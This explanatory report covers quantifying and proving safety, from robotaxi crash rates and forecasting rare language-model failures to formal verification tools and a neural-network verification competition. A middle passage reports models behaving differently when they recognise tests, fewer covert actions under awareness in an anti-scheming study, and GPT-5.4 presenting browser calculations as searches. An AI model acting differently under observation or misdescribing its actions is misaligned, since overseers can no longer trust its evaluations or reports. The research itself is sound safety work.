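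Waymo, which runs a taxi service in several American cities, had nearly reached the first of these distances by the end of June 2026, when its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
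|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The evidence for injuries in general is strong, because the rates correspond to about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and chance can't explain a difference that large. Waymo raises the human rate because it assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, but without this adjustment the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

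The figures for serious crashes imply that the system had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, a 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs only from about 1 to 15 per cent of the human rate.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo's summary figures combine them with serious injuries. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the 95 per cent bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. The mileage alone therefore can't show that the cars cause fewer deaths. The drop in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, provided that a serious crash involving a Waymo car isn't much more likely to be fatal than one between human drivers.

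The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation of the data. The software has also changed over those miles, so miles driven by an old version are evidence about the current one only if the updates haven't made it worse.

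### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can receive billions of queries, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing may still occur every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from queries that haven't yet produced a failure. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses a hundred times may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Like a robustness score, this probability measures how close a test came to a failure.

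The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest. It fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extends the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, gives reason to expect a nearly straight line for many distributions. Suppose, for example, that −ln p is 20 for the worst query in a hundred and 10 for the worst in a thousand. If the line is straight, −ln p halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

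| Number of queries | −ln p of the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 45 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

In this example, a thousand test queries would almost certainly have produced no failure, but the forecast for a million queries includes one that causes a failure more than a quarter of the time.

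Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time across all their test sizes, and 86 per cent of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

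A failure can be likely overall even when the worst query is unlikely to cause one. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

Measuring very small elicitation probabilities takes many answers to the same query, but importance sampling can reduce the number. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a version of the model steered towards harmful behaviour. The importance weights are likelihood ratios, which are easy to compute because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its word fragments. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using estimates of individual rare events as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

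The forecast did worse in a later test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low for all eleven models. In an example chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

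They identify two causes. The scores may not follow a straight line as far as the forecast extends it, or the test may lack a rare kind of query that appears in use. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion queries will include about a hundred. Extrapolating from the common prompts can't reveal the dangerous ones if the model treats them differently. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest scores fall on the line. In the example, this reduced the error to within a factor of two, but it changes the system instead of improving the estimate for the original.

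OpenAI instead counts failures in realistic conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write a new one. A grader then checked the new answers for 20 types of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the actual ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

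The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real environment, not to changes in what users asked. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which matter most when deciding on a release.

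### When the test differs from use

All these estimates depend on the test cases resembling the cases in real use. Suppose the lane car's test follows Assumption C, but the real road has a steady crosswind, so the pushes average 0.5 metres to the right instead of zero. The average offset becomes 1 metre, and the chance of being over the limit at a late step rises from 7.5 to about 4,700 in a million. Thirteen million runs under C would not reveal this increase, because none of them includes the crosswind.

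*Conformal prediction* makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so the pushes need not follow a normal distribution. It does assume that all the runs come from the same source. Suppose an engineer performs 999 runs and notes the largest final offset. The offset of the next run is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the earlier maximum is at most one in 1,000.

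But the argument holds only if the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probability. A change from calm air to a crosswind breaks this condition. In the lane example, the largest of 999 offsets under C is typically about 1.85 metres, and with the crosswind a new run exceeds that about 7 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. Some versions correct for such changes by weighting the test runs by likelihood ratios between use and test, which requires knowing how the two differ. Conformal prediction also needs many runs when failures are rare. A guarantee of 7.5 in a million takes about 134,000 runs.

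Testing a language model can change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

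A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. In the tests for misaligned behaviour, however, GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed how the model was being overseen in 62 to 76 per cent of runs, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. It explicitly stated that the model's alignment was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

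Evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues raised and lowered this awareness and found that models took fewer covert actions when it was higher. A low failure rate in such a test may therefore underestimate the rate in use, and running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

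Replaying real conversations largely removes the signs that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. But OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. To study rarer behaviours, researchers still have to construct situations that provoke them, and models recognise these tests most easily.

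## Proving that a modelled system never fails

A proof can cover every disturbance in a definite allowed set, for a mathematical model of the system, whereas searching and sampling always leave some out. The verifier tracks the set of all states the system could be in, rather than following one run at a time.

### Following a set instead of a run

In the lane example under Assumption A, no push is larger than 1 metre. If the offset is at most u at one step, it is therefore at most 0.5u + 1 at the next. Under Assumption B, where pushes can reach 1.5 metres, it is at most 0.5u + 1.5. Starting from 0, the largest possible offsets are:

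| Step | Assumption A | Assumption B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.8125 |
| Value approached in the long run | 2 | 3 |

After three steps under A, the *reachable set* consists of every offset from −1.75 to 1.75 metres. One line of arithmetic covers infinitely many runs because it holds for every push within the limit.

Four lines of arithmetic cover only four steps, though. To cover all future steps, the verifier needs an *invariant*, a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside. Under A, the offsets of at most 2 metres form an invariant, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The car starts inside this set, and every offset in it is below 2.5 metres, so the car meets its specification at every step as long as the real pushes stay within 1 metre. The invariant doesn't have to be the smallest one. The offsets of at most 2.5 metres also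 work, because 0.5 × 2.5 + 1 is only 2.25.

Under B, the car's offset can first exceed 2.5 metres at the third step. This violates the specification, so no invariant can prove it. The specification always holds if the pushes never exceed 1.25 metres, since 0.5 × 2.5 + 1.25 = 2.5.

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare computing reachable sets with finding an invariant. Computing reachable sets is highly automatic, but it usually covers a limited time span and can be imprecise for systems that are nonlinear or switch between modes. An invariant covers all time, but a person often has to propose it. Engineers can also use an invariant while the system is running, by switching to a backup controller before the system leaves the invariant set.

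### Why a proof can fail on a safe system

The lane car's reachable set is an interval, which two numbers describe exactly. With more variables, the set can have a complicated shape, so most tools compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the system may be able to reach that state or the approximation may have added it, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

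The approximation error can grow at every step. Suppose a system has two variables, x and y, and rotates its state 45 degrees around the origin at each step. The state can start anywhere in the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, and x must never exceed 2.5. The corners of the square are 1.41 from the origin, so x never exceeds 1.41 and the system is safe.

Suppose the verifier can store only upright boxes. After one step, the true set is a square standing on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original. At the next step, the verifier turns the whole box, including corners that the system can't reach, and draws another upright box around the result. After three steps the box extends to 2.83, so the proof fails. After eight steps the true set is back in its original position, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide.

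Splitting the starting square reduces the error. If the verifier cuts the square into 400 smaller ones and follows each separately, the computed set stays within 1.91 for a full turn, which is enough to prove safety for those eight steps. But the boxes grow by another factor of 16 with each further turn. Splitting also becomes impractical with many variables, since cutting the range of each of ten variables into twenty slices would produce about ten trillion boxes.

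A better shape avoids the problem. A *zonotope* consists of a centre c and several vectors g₁, ..., gₘ called generators. It contains every point

c + a₁g₁ + ... + aₘgₘ

where each of the numbers a₁, ..., aₘ lies between −1 and 1. The starting square has its centre at the origin and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). To turn the square, the verifier turns its generators. This is exact, so after eight steps the zonotope is the original square again. The same method is exact for any linear system without disturbances.

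Disturbances add new generators at every step. To keep the calculation manageable, tools merge some of them, which brings back some error, so engineers have to balance accuracy against computing time. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the ARCH competition in which three vehicles drive in a row and can lose radio contact at any time. For a loose limit on the distance between vehicles, the tool CORA used up to 400 generators per variable and took 7.8 seconds. For a stricter limit, it used 800 generators per variable and time steps less than half as long, and took 25 seconds.

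Nonlinear systems bend the set, so a zonotope no longer fits it exactly. Many tools then use a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial plus an interval for its error. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through the equation x′ = x², where x′ is the rate of change of x. The starting value z is between 1 and 1.25, and the time t runs from 0 to 0.125. The polynomial z + z²t approximates the solution, with a guessed error of at most 0.125 in either direction. The verifier substitutes this whole band into the equation, integrates, and finds that the new error lies between −0.047 and 0.082. Because the result lies inside the guessed band, a theorem guarantees that the true solution does too.

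### Barrier certificates

The rotating system has a much shorter proof. Turning a point around the origin doesn't change its distance from the origin, so the function

B(x, y) = x² + y² − 2

keeps the same value throughout a run. It is zero or negative everywhere in the starting square. Wherever x exceeds 2.5, it is more than 4.25. The system therefore can't get from its starting square to an unsafe state, however many turns it makes.

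A function of this kind is a *barrier certificate*. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- No allowed step takes the system from a state where B is zero or negative to one where it is positive.

The states where B is zero or negative then form an invariant. For the lane car under Assumption A, x − 2 is a barrier certificate. For a system described by differential equations, the third condition holds if B never increases as the system moves.

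A benchmark about a chemical reaction shows how much work a good invariant can save. Three substances have the concentrations x, y and z, which change according to

x′ = −αx + βyz

y′ = αx − βyz − γy²

z′ = γy²

The right-hand sides add up to zero, so the total x + y + z never changes. In the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* by Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), the tools that compute reachable sets took between 69 and 6,287 seconds to bound this total to an interval of width 0.00001 after 40 seconds of reaction. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proved in half a second that the total is exactly constant, for any values of α, β and γ. However, the reachable sets also bound the amount of each substance, which this proof does not.

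Most systems have no such obvious conserved quantity. A program can search for a barrier certificate by taking a polynomial with unknown coefficients and looking for values that reduce each required inequality to a statement about a sum of squares, which can't be negative. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes PRoTECT, a tool that searches this way and tries polynomials of several degrees in parallel. PRoTECT was one of six tools in the nonlinear category in 2026 (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). If the search finds nothing, the system may still be safe, because the proof may need a polynomial of higher degree or a different kind of function.

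### Checking every state of a finite system

If a system has finitely many states, a program can visit them all. *Model checking* begins with the starting states, adds every state that the system can reach from them in one step, and repeats this until no new states appear. If it finds an unsafe state, the path to that state is a counterexample. If it finishes without finding one, the system is safe. The method is sound and complete, given enough time and memory.

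The number of states is the main obstacle. A system of 30 switches has about a billion states, and one of 100 switches has about 10³⁰. Computer scientists call this growth the *state explosion*. Model checkers reduce the work by describing large groups of states with a single formula, by skipping orderings of events that lead to the same result as one already checked, or by ignoring details that don't affect the specification.

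Grouping states also makes it possible to check a continuous system. Suppose the model checker divides the lane into cells half a metre wide, each including its right-hand edge. Under Assumption A, the car can reach only the eight cells between −2 and 2 metres, so it is safe. With cells 1.3 metres wide, the same check fails because the car can reach the cell from 1.3 to 2.6 metres, part of which is beyond the limit. The model checker doesn't track where the car is within a cell. The usual remedy is to check whether the path to the apparent failure is possible in the original system and, if it isn't, to divide the cells along it more finely.

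### Proofs about probabilities

Under Assumption C, a push can have any size, so the car can reach any offset in a single step and no invariant keeps it within its limit. A verifier can still prove an upper bound on the failure probability. Take a function B that is never negative and whose expected value rises by at most c per step. If B has the value b at the start and is at least L in every unsafe state, the probability of failure within N steps is at most

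(b + cN)/L

For the lane car, let B be x². Its expected value after the next step is 0.25x² + 0.25, so c is 0.25. B starts at 0 and is at least 6.25 beyond the limit, so the probability of failure over 20 steps is at most (20 × 0.25)/6.25, or 80 per cent. The function e⁵ˣ gives a much tighter bound, about 1 per cent. The probability is in fact at most 0.015 per cent, because the chance of being over the limit is at most 7.5 in a million at each step. All three bounds are correct, but only the two smaller ones would be useful to an engineer. None of them depends on sampling, so they don't have the 5 per cent chance of error that comes with a 95 per cent confidence bound.

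*Probabilistic model checking* calculates such probabilities for a finite system. Suppose a camera is working, degraded or failed. At each step, a working camera has a 1 per cent chance of becoming degraded and otherwise stays working. A degraded camera has a 90 per cent chance of recovering and a 10 per cent chance of failing. The chance that a working camera fails within two steps is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Within three steps, it is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.199 per cent, because the camera either stays working or becomes degraded in the first step. The program calculates each longer period in the same way, from the results for one step fewer.

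For continuous systems, tools such as IMPaCT and IntervalMDP.jl divide the states into cells. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system is, so the tools use a range for each probability and produce a range for the final answer. Abate and colleagues say it is particularly challenging to estimate the probability of reaching rare unsafe states, such as a collision between two passenger aircraft.

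### What no verifier can do

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice established the exact limit that follows from the halting problem. He proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do.

A perfect checker for any such property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a program that runs for ever without producing output lacks the property, and some other program G has it. To find out whether a program P halts, we can write a new program that runs P and then behaves like G. The new program has the property exactly when P halts, so checking it for the property determines whether P halts. If the program that runs for ever does have the property, the same argument applies to the property's negation.

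Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, and it does not apply to a checker that may return "unknown". A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so model checking could decide its properties in principle, though usually not in practice.

A similar limit applies to *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous change with sudden switches. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature changes gradually while the heater switches on and off. In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it can reach a given state. This holds even for some classes in which every variable changes at a constant rate. A continuous variable can store any whole number n, for example as 1/2ⁿ, so a few variables can replace an unlimited memory, which lets the system simulate any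 computer program.

An algorithm can always decide the question for some simpler classes, such as timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks that run at the same speed and can be reset. Tools have also proved many individual systems outside these classes safe. In one version of the three-vehicle benchmark, CORA proved that the vehicles keep their distance for unlimited time, even though radio contact can fail and return repeatedly. Althoff and colleagues explain that the tool took the reachable set at 50 seconds, enlarged it by 1 per cent, and checked that the system re-enters the enlarged set. The same reasoning then applies to every later period.

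### What current tools can prove

The size of system a tool can handle depends strongly on the kind of system. The largest examples in the 2026 competition are linear models of heat spreading through a block, where the question is how hot the centre can get. CORA solved a version with 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes. It didn't have to store the whole reachable set, because the question concerns only one temperature. Neither CORA nor the other participant in the linear category, JuliaReach, solved the version with a million variables.

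Developers often tune their tools to the published benchmarks, so the organisers also generate random problems that nobody has seen in advance. CORA solved all six, including one with 5,000 variables, which took 27 seconds. JuliaReach solved none of the problems with 500 or more variables.

Nonlinear systems are much harder to verify. A 2025 benchmark with two linked oscillators has only five variables, one of them an unknown constant. Geretti and colleagues report that only JuliaReach handled it properly, while numerical problems prevented Ariadne and CORA from finishing in a reasonable time. *Verse* (2026) presents a tool for systems with several interacting agents. The tool solved this benchmark and five others from the competition.

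The tools can also produce wrong results. Qian and Platzer wrote a separate program that checks the steps of a reachability calculation, and proved the program correct. Of 17 calculations for problems from the competition, it accepted all eight by Ariadne and rejected all nine by Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejected calculation can still have a correct result, because the computed set may contain every reachable state even if the argument for it is faulty.

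But the rejections led them to examples where the results themselves were wrong. The errors were tiny, but a verifier that makes them isn't sound. For x′ = x² with a starting value of 1, the exact solution at time 0.125 is 8/7, and the solver that JuliaReach uses gave an upper bound that was too low by about 0.0000018. In another, Flow* reported that a system was safe although one of the system's runs exceeded the limit by about 0.00000005.

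Rerunning the tools would not have revealed the problem, because a program with a fault in its arithmetic can give the same wrong answer every time. In *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner (2026) judged the results of all the tools they evaluated to be repeatable, including JuliaReach's.

### Proving part of an aircraft system safe

*Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system* points out that engineers usually design industrial systems to meet operational needs, not to make proofs easy. ACAS X, the system in which adaptive stress testing found near mid-air collisions, chooses its advice using a table of scores that divides a space of five variables into more than 29 million regions. That is too many to include in a proof about the moving aircraft.

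Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore left the table out of the proof in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). For each piece of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", they worked out the positions and speeds from which it prevents a near mid-air collision. They then compared these safe regions with the table.

Jeannin and colleagues' model of the collision avoidance system ACAS X assumes that both aircraft fly in straight lines when seen from above and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot responds within a fixed delay and accelerates vertically at or above a given rate. When the advice is to climb, the slowest permitted response follows a path that curves upwards until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed, then continues in a straight line. Any pilot who follows the advice stays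 on or above this path, so the advice is safe if the other aircraft always remains far enough below the path or to the side of it. They proved this in the theorem prover KeYmaera X using symbols instead of specific speeds and delays, so the result also applies to later versions of ACAS X.

The comparison covered the 648 billion situations for which the table stores scores and took about eight days on a computer cluster. The first test required the advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it indefinitely. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, the table's advice failed this test in about 15 billion situations where other advice would have passed. Many of these failures were harmless, because ACAS X avoids alarming pilots early and can strengthen or reverse its advice later.

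Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved that, in a second kind of region, later advice can still prevent a near collision. Between 32 and 899 million situations failed this test although safe advice was available. In one of them, an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, while another, 300 feet above it, is descending at 3,000. The table's advice for the lower aircraft is to keep descending. Even the strongest later instruction to descend, at 2,500 feet per minute, can't get it out of the way, and by then it is too late to climb. An initial instruction to climb would have prevented the near collision.

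Not every situation on these lists is dangerous, because the proof shows that advice inside a safe region works without showing that advice outside it fails. No available advice met the conditions in a further 10 to 14 billion situations.

The lists still helped find real faults. In one case, an aircraft is climbing and would pass about 560 feet above another that is descending towards it. The table's advice is to stop climbing, which leads to a near mid-air collision unless ACAS X corrects the advice in time. The development team had independently found the same fault in simulations and was already working on a fix.

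Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison doesn't cover situations between the stored ones, for which ACAS X calculates scores in flight. It also assumes that the system has the exact position and speed of both aircraft.

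## Proving properties of neural networks

A neural network is a calculation with fixed weights, so a verifier can treat it like any other mathematical model. The verifier usually analyzes a single calculation rather than a run over time, and checks whether the output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given region.

For an image classifier, the region is often a photograph and all slightly altered versions of it, usually those in which no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε. The condition is that the classifier gives the same answer for all of these images, a property called *local robustness*. Other properties cover much larger regions, such as every position from which a collision avoidance network might have to give advice.

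### Bounding the output of a small network

Most networks alternate between computing weighted sums of numbers and applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum. This function is most often the *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each weighted sum, together with the function applied to it, is a neuron.

A network with two neurons can compute the absolute value of a number:

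y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and a verifier has to prove that y is at most 1.5. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a range for each neuron and combines the ranges. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

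Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the first term is at most 1 and the second is 0. The output is therefore at most 1 over the whole region, which completes the proof.

*Linear bound propagation* gets the same result without splitting because it tracks how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line joining the ends of its graph, and ReLU(−x) is likewise at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.

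For a neuron whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the general bounds are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier substitutes these bounds layer by layer until only a linear function of the network's inputs remains. The largest value of such a function over a box is easy to calculate.

Linear bounds can also be too loose. The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but for x between −1 and 1 the best upper bound from these lines is 0.75, with α = 0.5, which is too loose to prove that y is at most 0.6. If the verifier splits the region at zero, both terms are 0 on the left half. On the right half, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and choosing α = 1 gives an upper bound of x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

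*Branch and bound* automates this. The verifier calculates a bound for the whole region. If the bound doesn't settle whether the condition holds, the verifier splits the region in two and bounds each part separately. It discards each part where it proves the condition and keeps splitting the others until no parts are left or it finds a counterexample. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, which makes that neuron linear in each part.

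Once the verifier has fixed the case for every neuron, the whole network is linear and the verifier can compute an exact answer. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the tool PyRAT as complete in this sense.

### Why exact verification is hard

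If 300 neurons can each be in either case, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good bounds rule out most of them, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. This is because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017 and that the lecture slides *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* cite. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but an algorithm that could find one quickly for every network could also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

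The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In each puzzle, we have to assign true or false to a list of variables so that every clause in another list, such as "a or b or not c", holds. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For the example clause, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when a and b are false and c is true, which is the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. To rule out values in between, the network also calculates x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise.

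The network adds up all these terms. The total is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle, so any counterexample to "the output is always positive" is a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness for this reason but remain sound.

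### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, and each problem had its own time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gained none for "unknown", and lost 150 for an incorrect result.

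The best-known group of problems concerns ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn instructions. The tools check four properties on every network and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Researchers' first attempts took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved all 186 within the 116-second limit for each problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems.

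The table shows the results for the whole main track. Not every tool attempted every group.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Problems solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
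| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the problems. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and runs on a graphics card. Vibecheck came a close second. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

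The last column includes two kinds of error: declaring a false property true, and reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes its result partly to a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples, which made them invalid. The organisers accepted none of them. Most of NeuralSAT's errors came from one group of problems about classifying sentences. It solved 963 of the 1,080 problems there but made 86 errors, so its score for that group was −3,270 points.

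### How the organisers decide who is right

The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A claim that a property is true counts as correct unless another tool refutes it.

A tool can make very few errors without being sound, as SobolBox shows. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and can declare a property true if it finds no violation, which is not a proof. Its developer calls these results unsound, but 204 of them counted as correct, and the tool made only two errors. On ACAS Xu, it was credited with 115 proofs and no errors. The error count is low because most properties that survive a good search are true.

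Judging verification tools fairly also requires a strict test for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the specification to allow for rounding. For example, the absolute-value network's output is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005, just outside that range, would be accepted as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct.

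In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region and ran the network themselves on a fixed software version. If the output violated the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its counterexample couldn't be used against another tool's proof. Some borderline cases still depend on how the reference software rounds.

Problems with known answers are a better test. The SAT ReLU group consists of 100 logic puzzles converted into networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. Half of the puzzles have a solution, so half of the properties are false. Four tools got all 100 right. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, made its 14 errors in this group, all on false properties.

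SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them. PyRAT found seven and CORA found none, but neither declared a false property true. Both proved the same 14 properties as α,β-CROWN and left the rest open. NeuralSAT found 13 counterexamples and made eight errors. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers directly in the scoring.

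### What it costs to make a network provable

Verifiers work best on networks trained to be easy to verify. *Certified training* produces such networks by calculating bounds on the output and adjusting the weights to tighten those bounds. The usual measure of success is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness.

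Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks of this kind, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
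|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Modern classifiers without such training get well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right. The normal network for 8/255 gets only 57 per cent right, partly because it is small. For about 22 per cent of images, its answer is right but the verifier doesn't certify it. Time limits account for at most 1.34 of these 22 points. For most of these images, the network changes its answer somewhere in the region.

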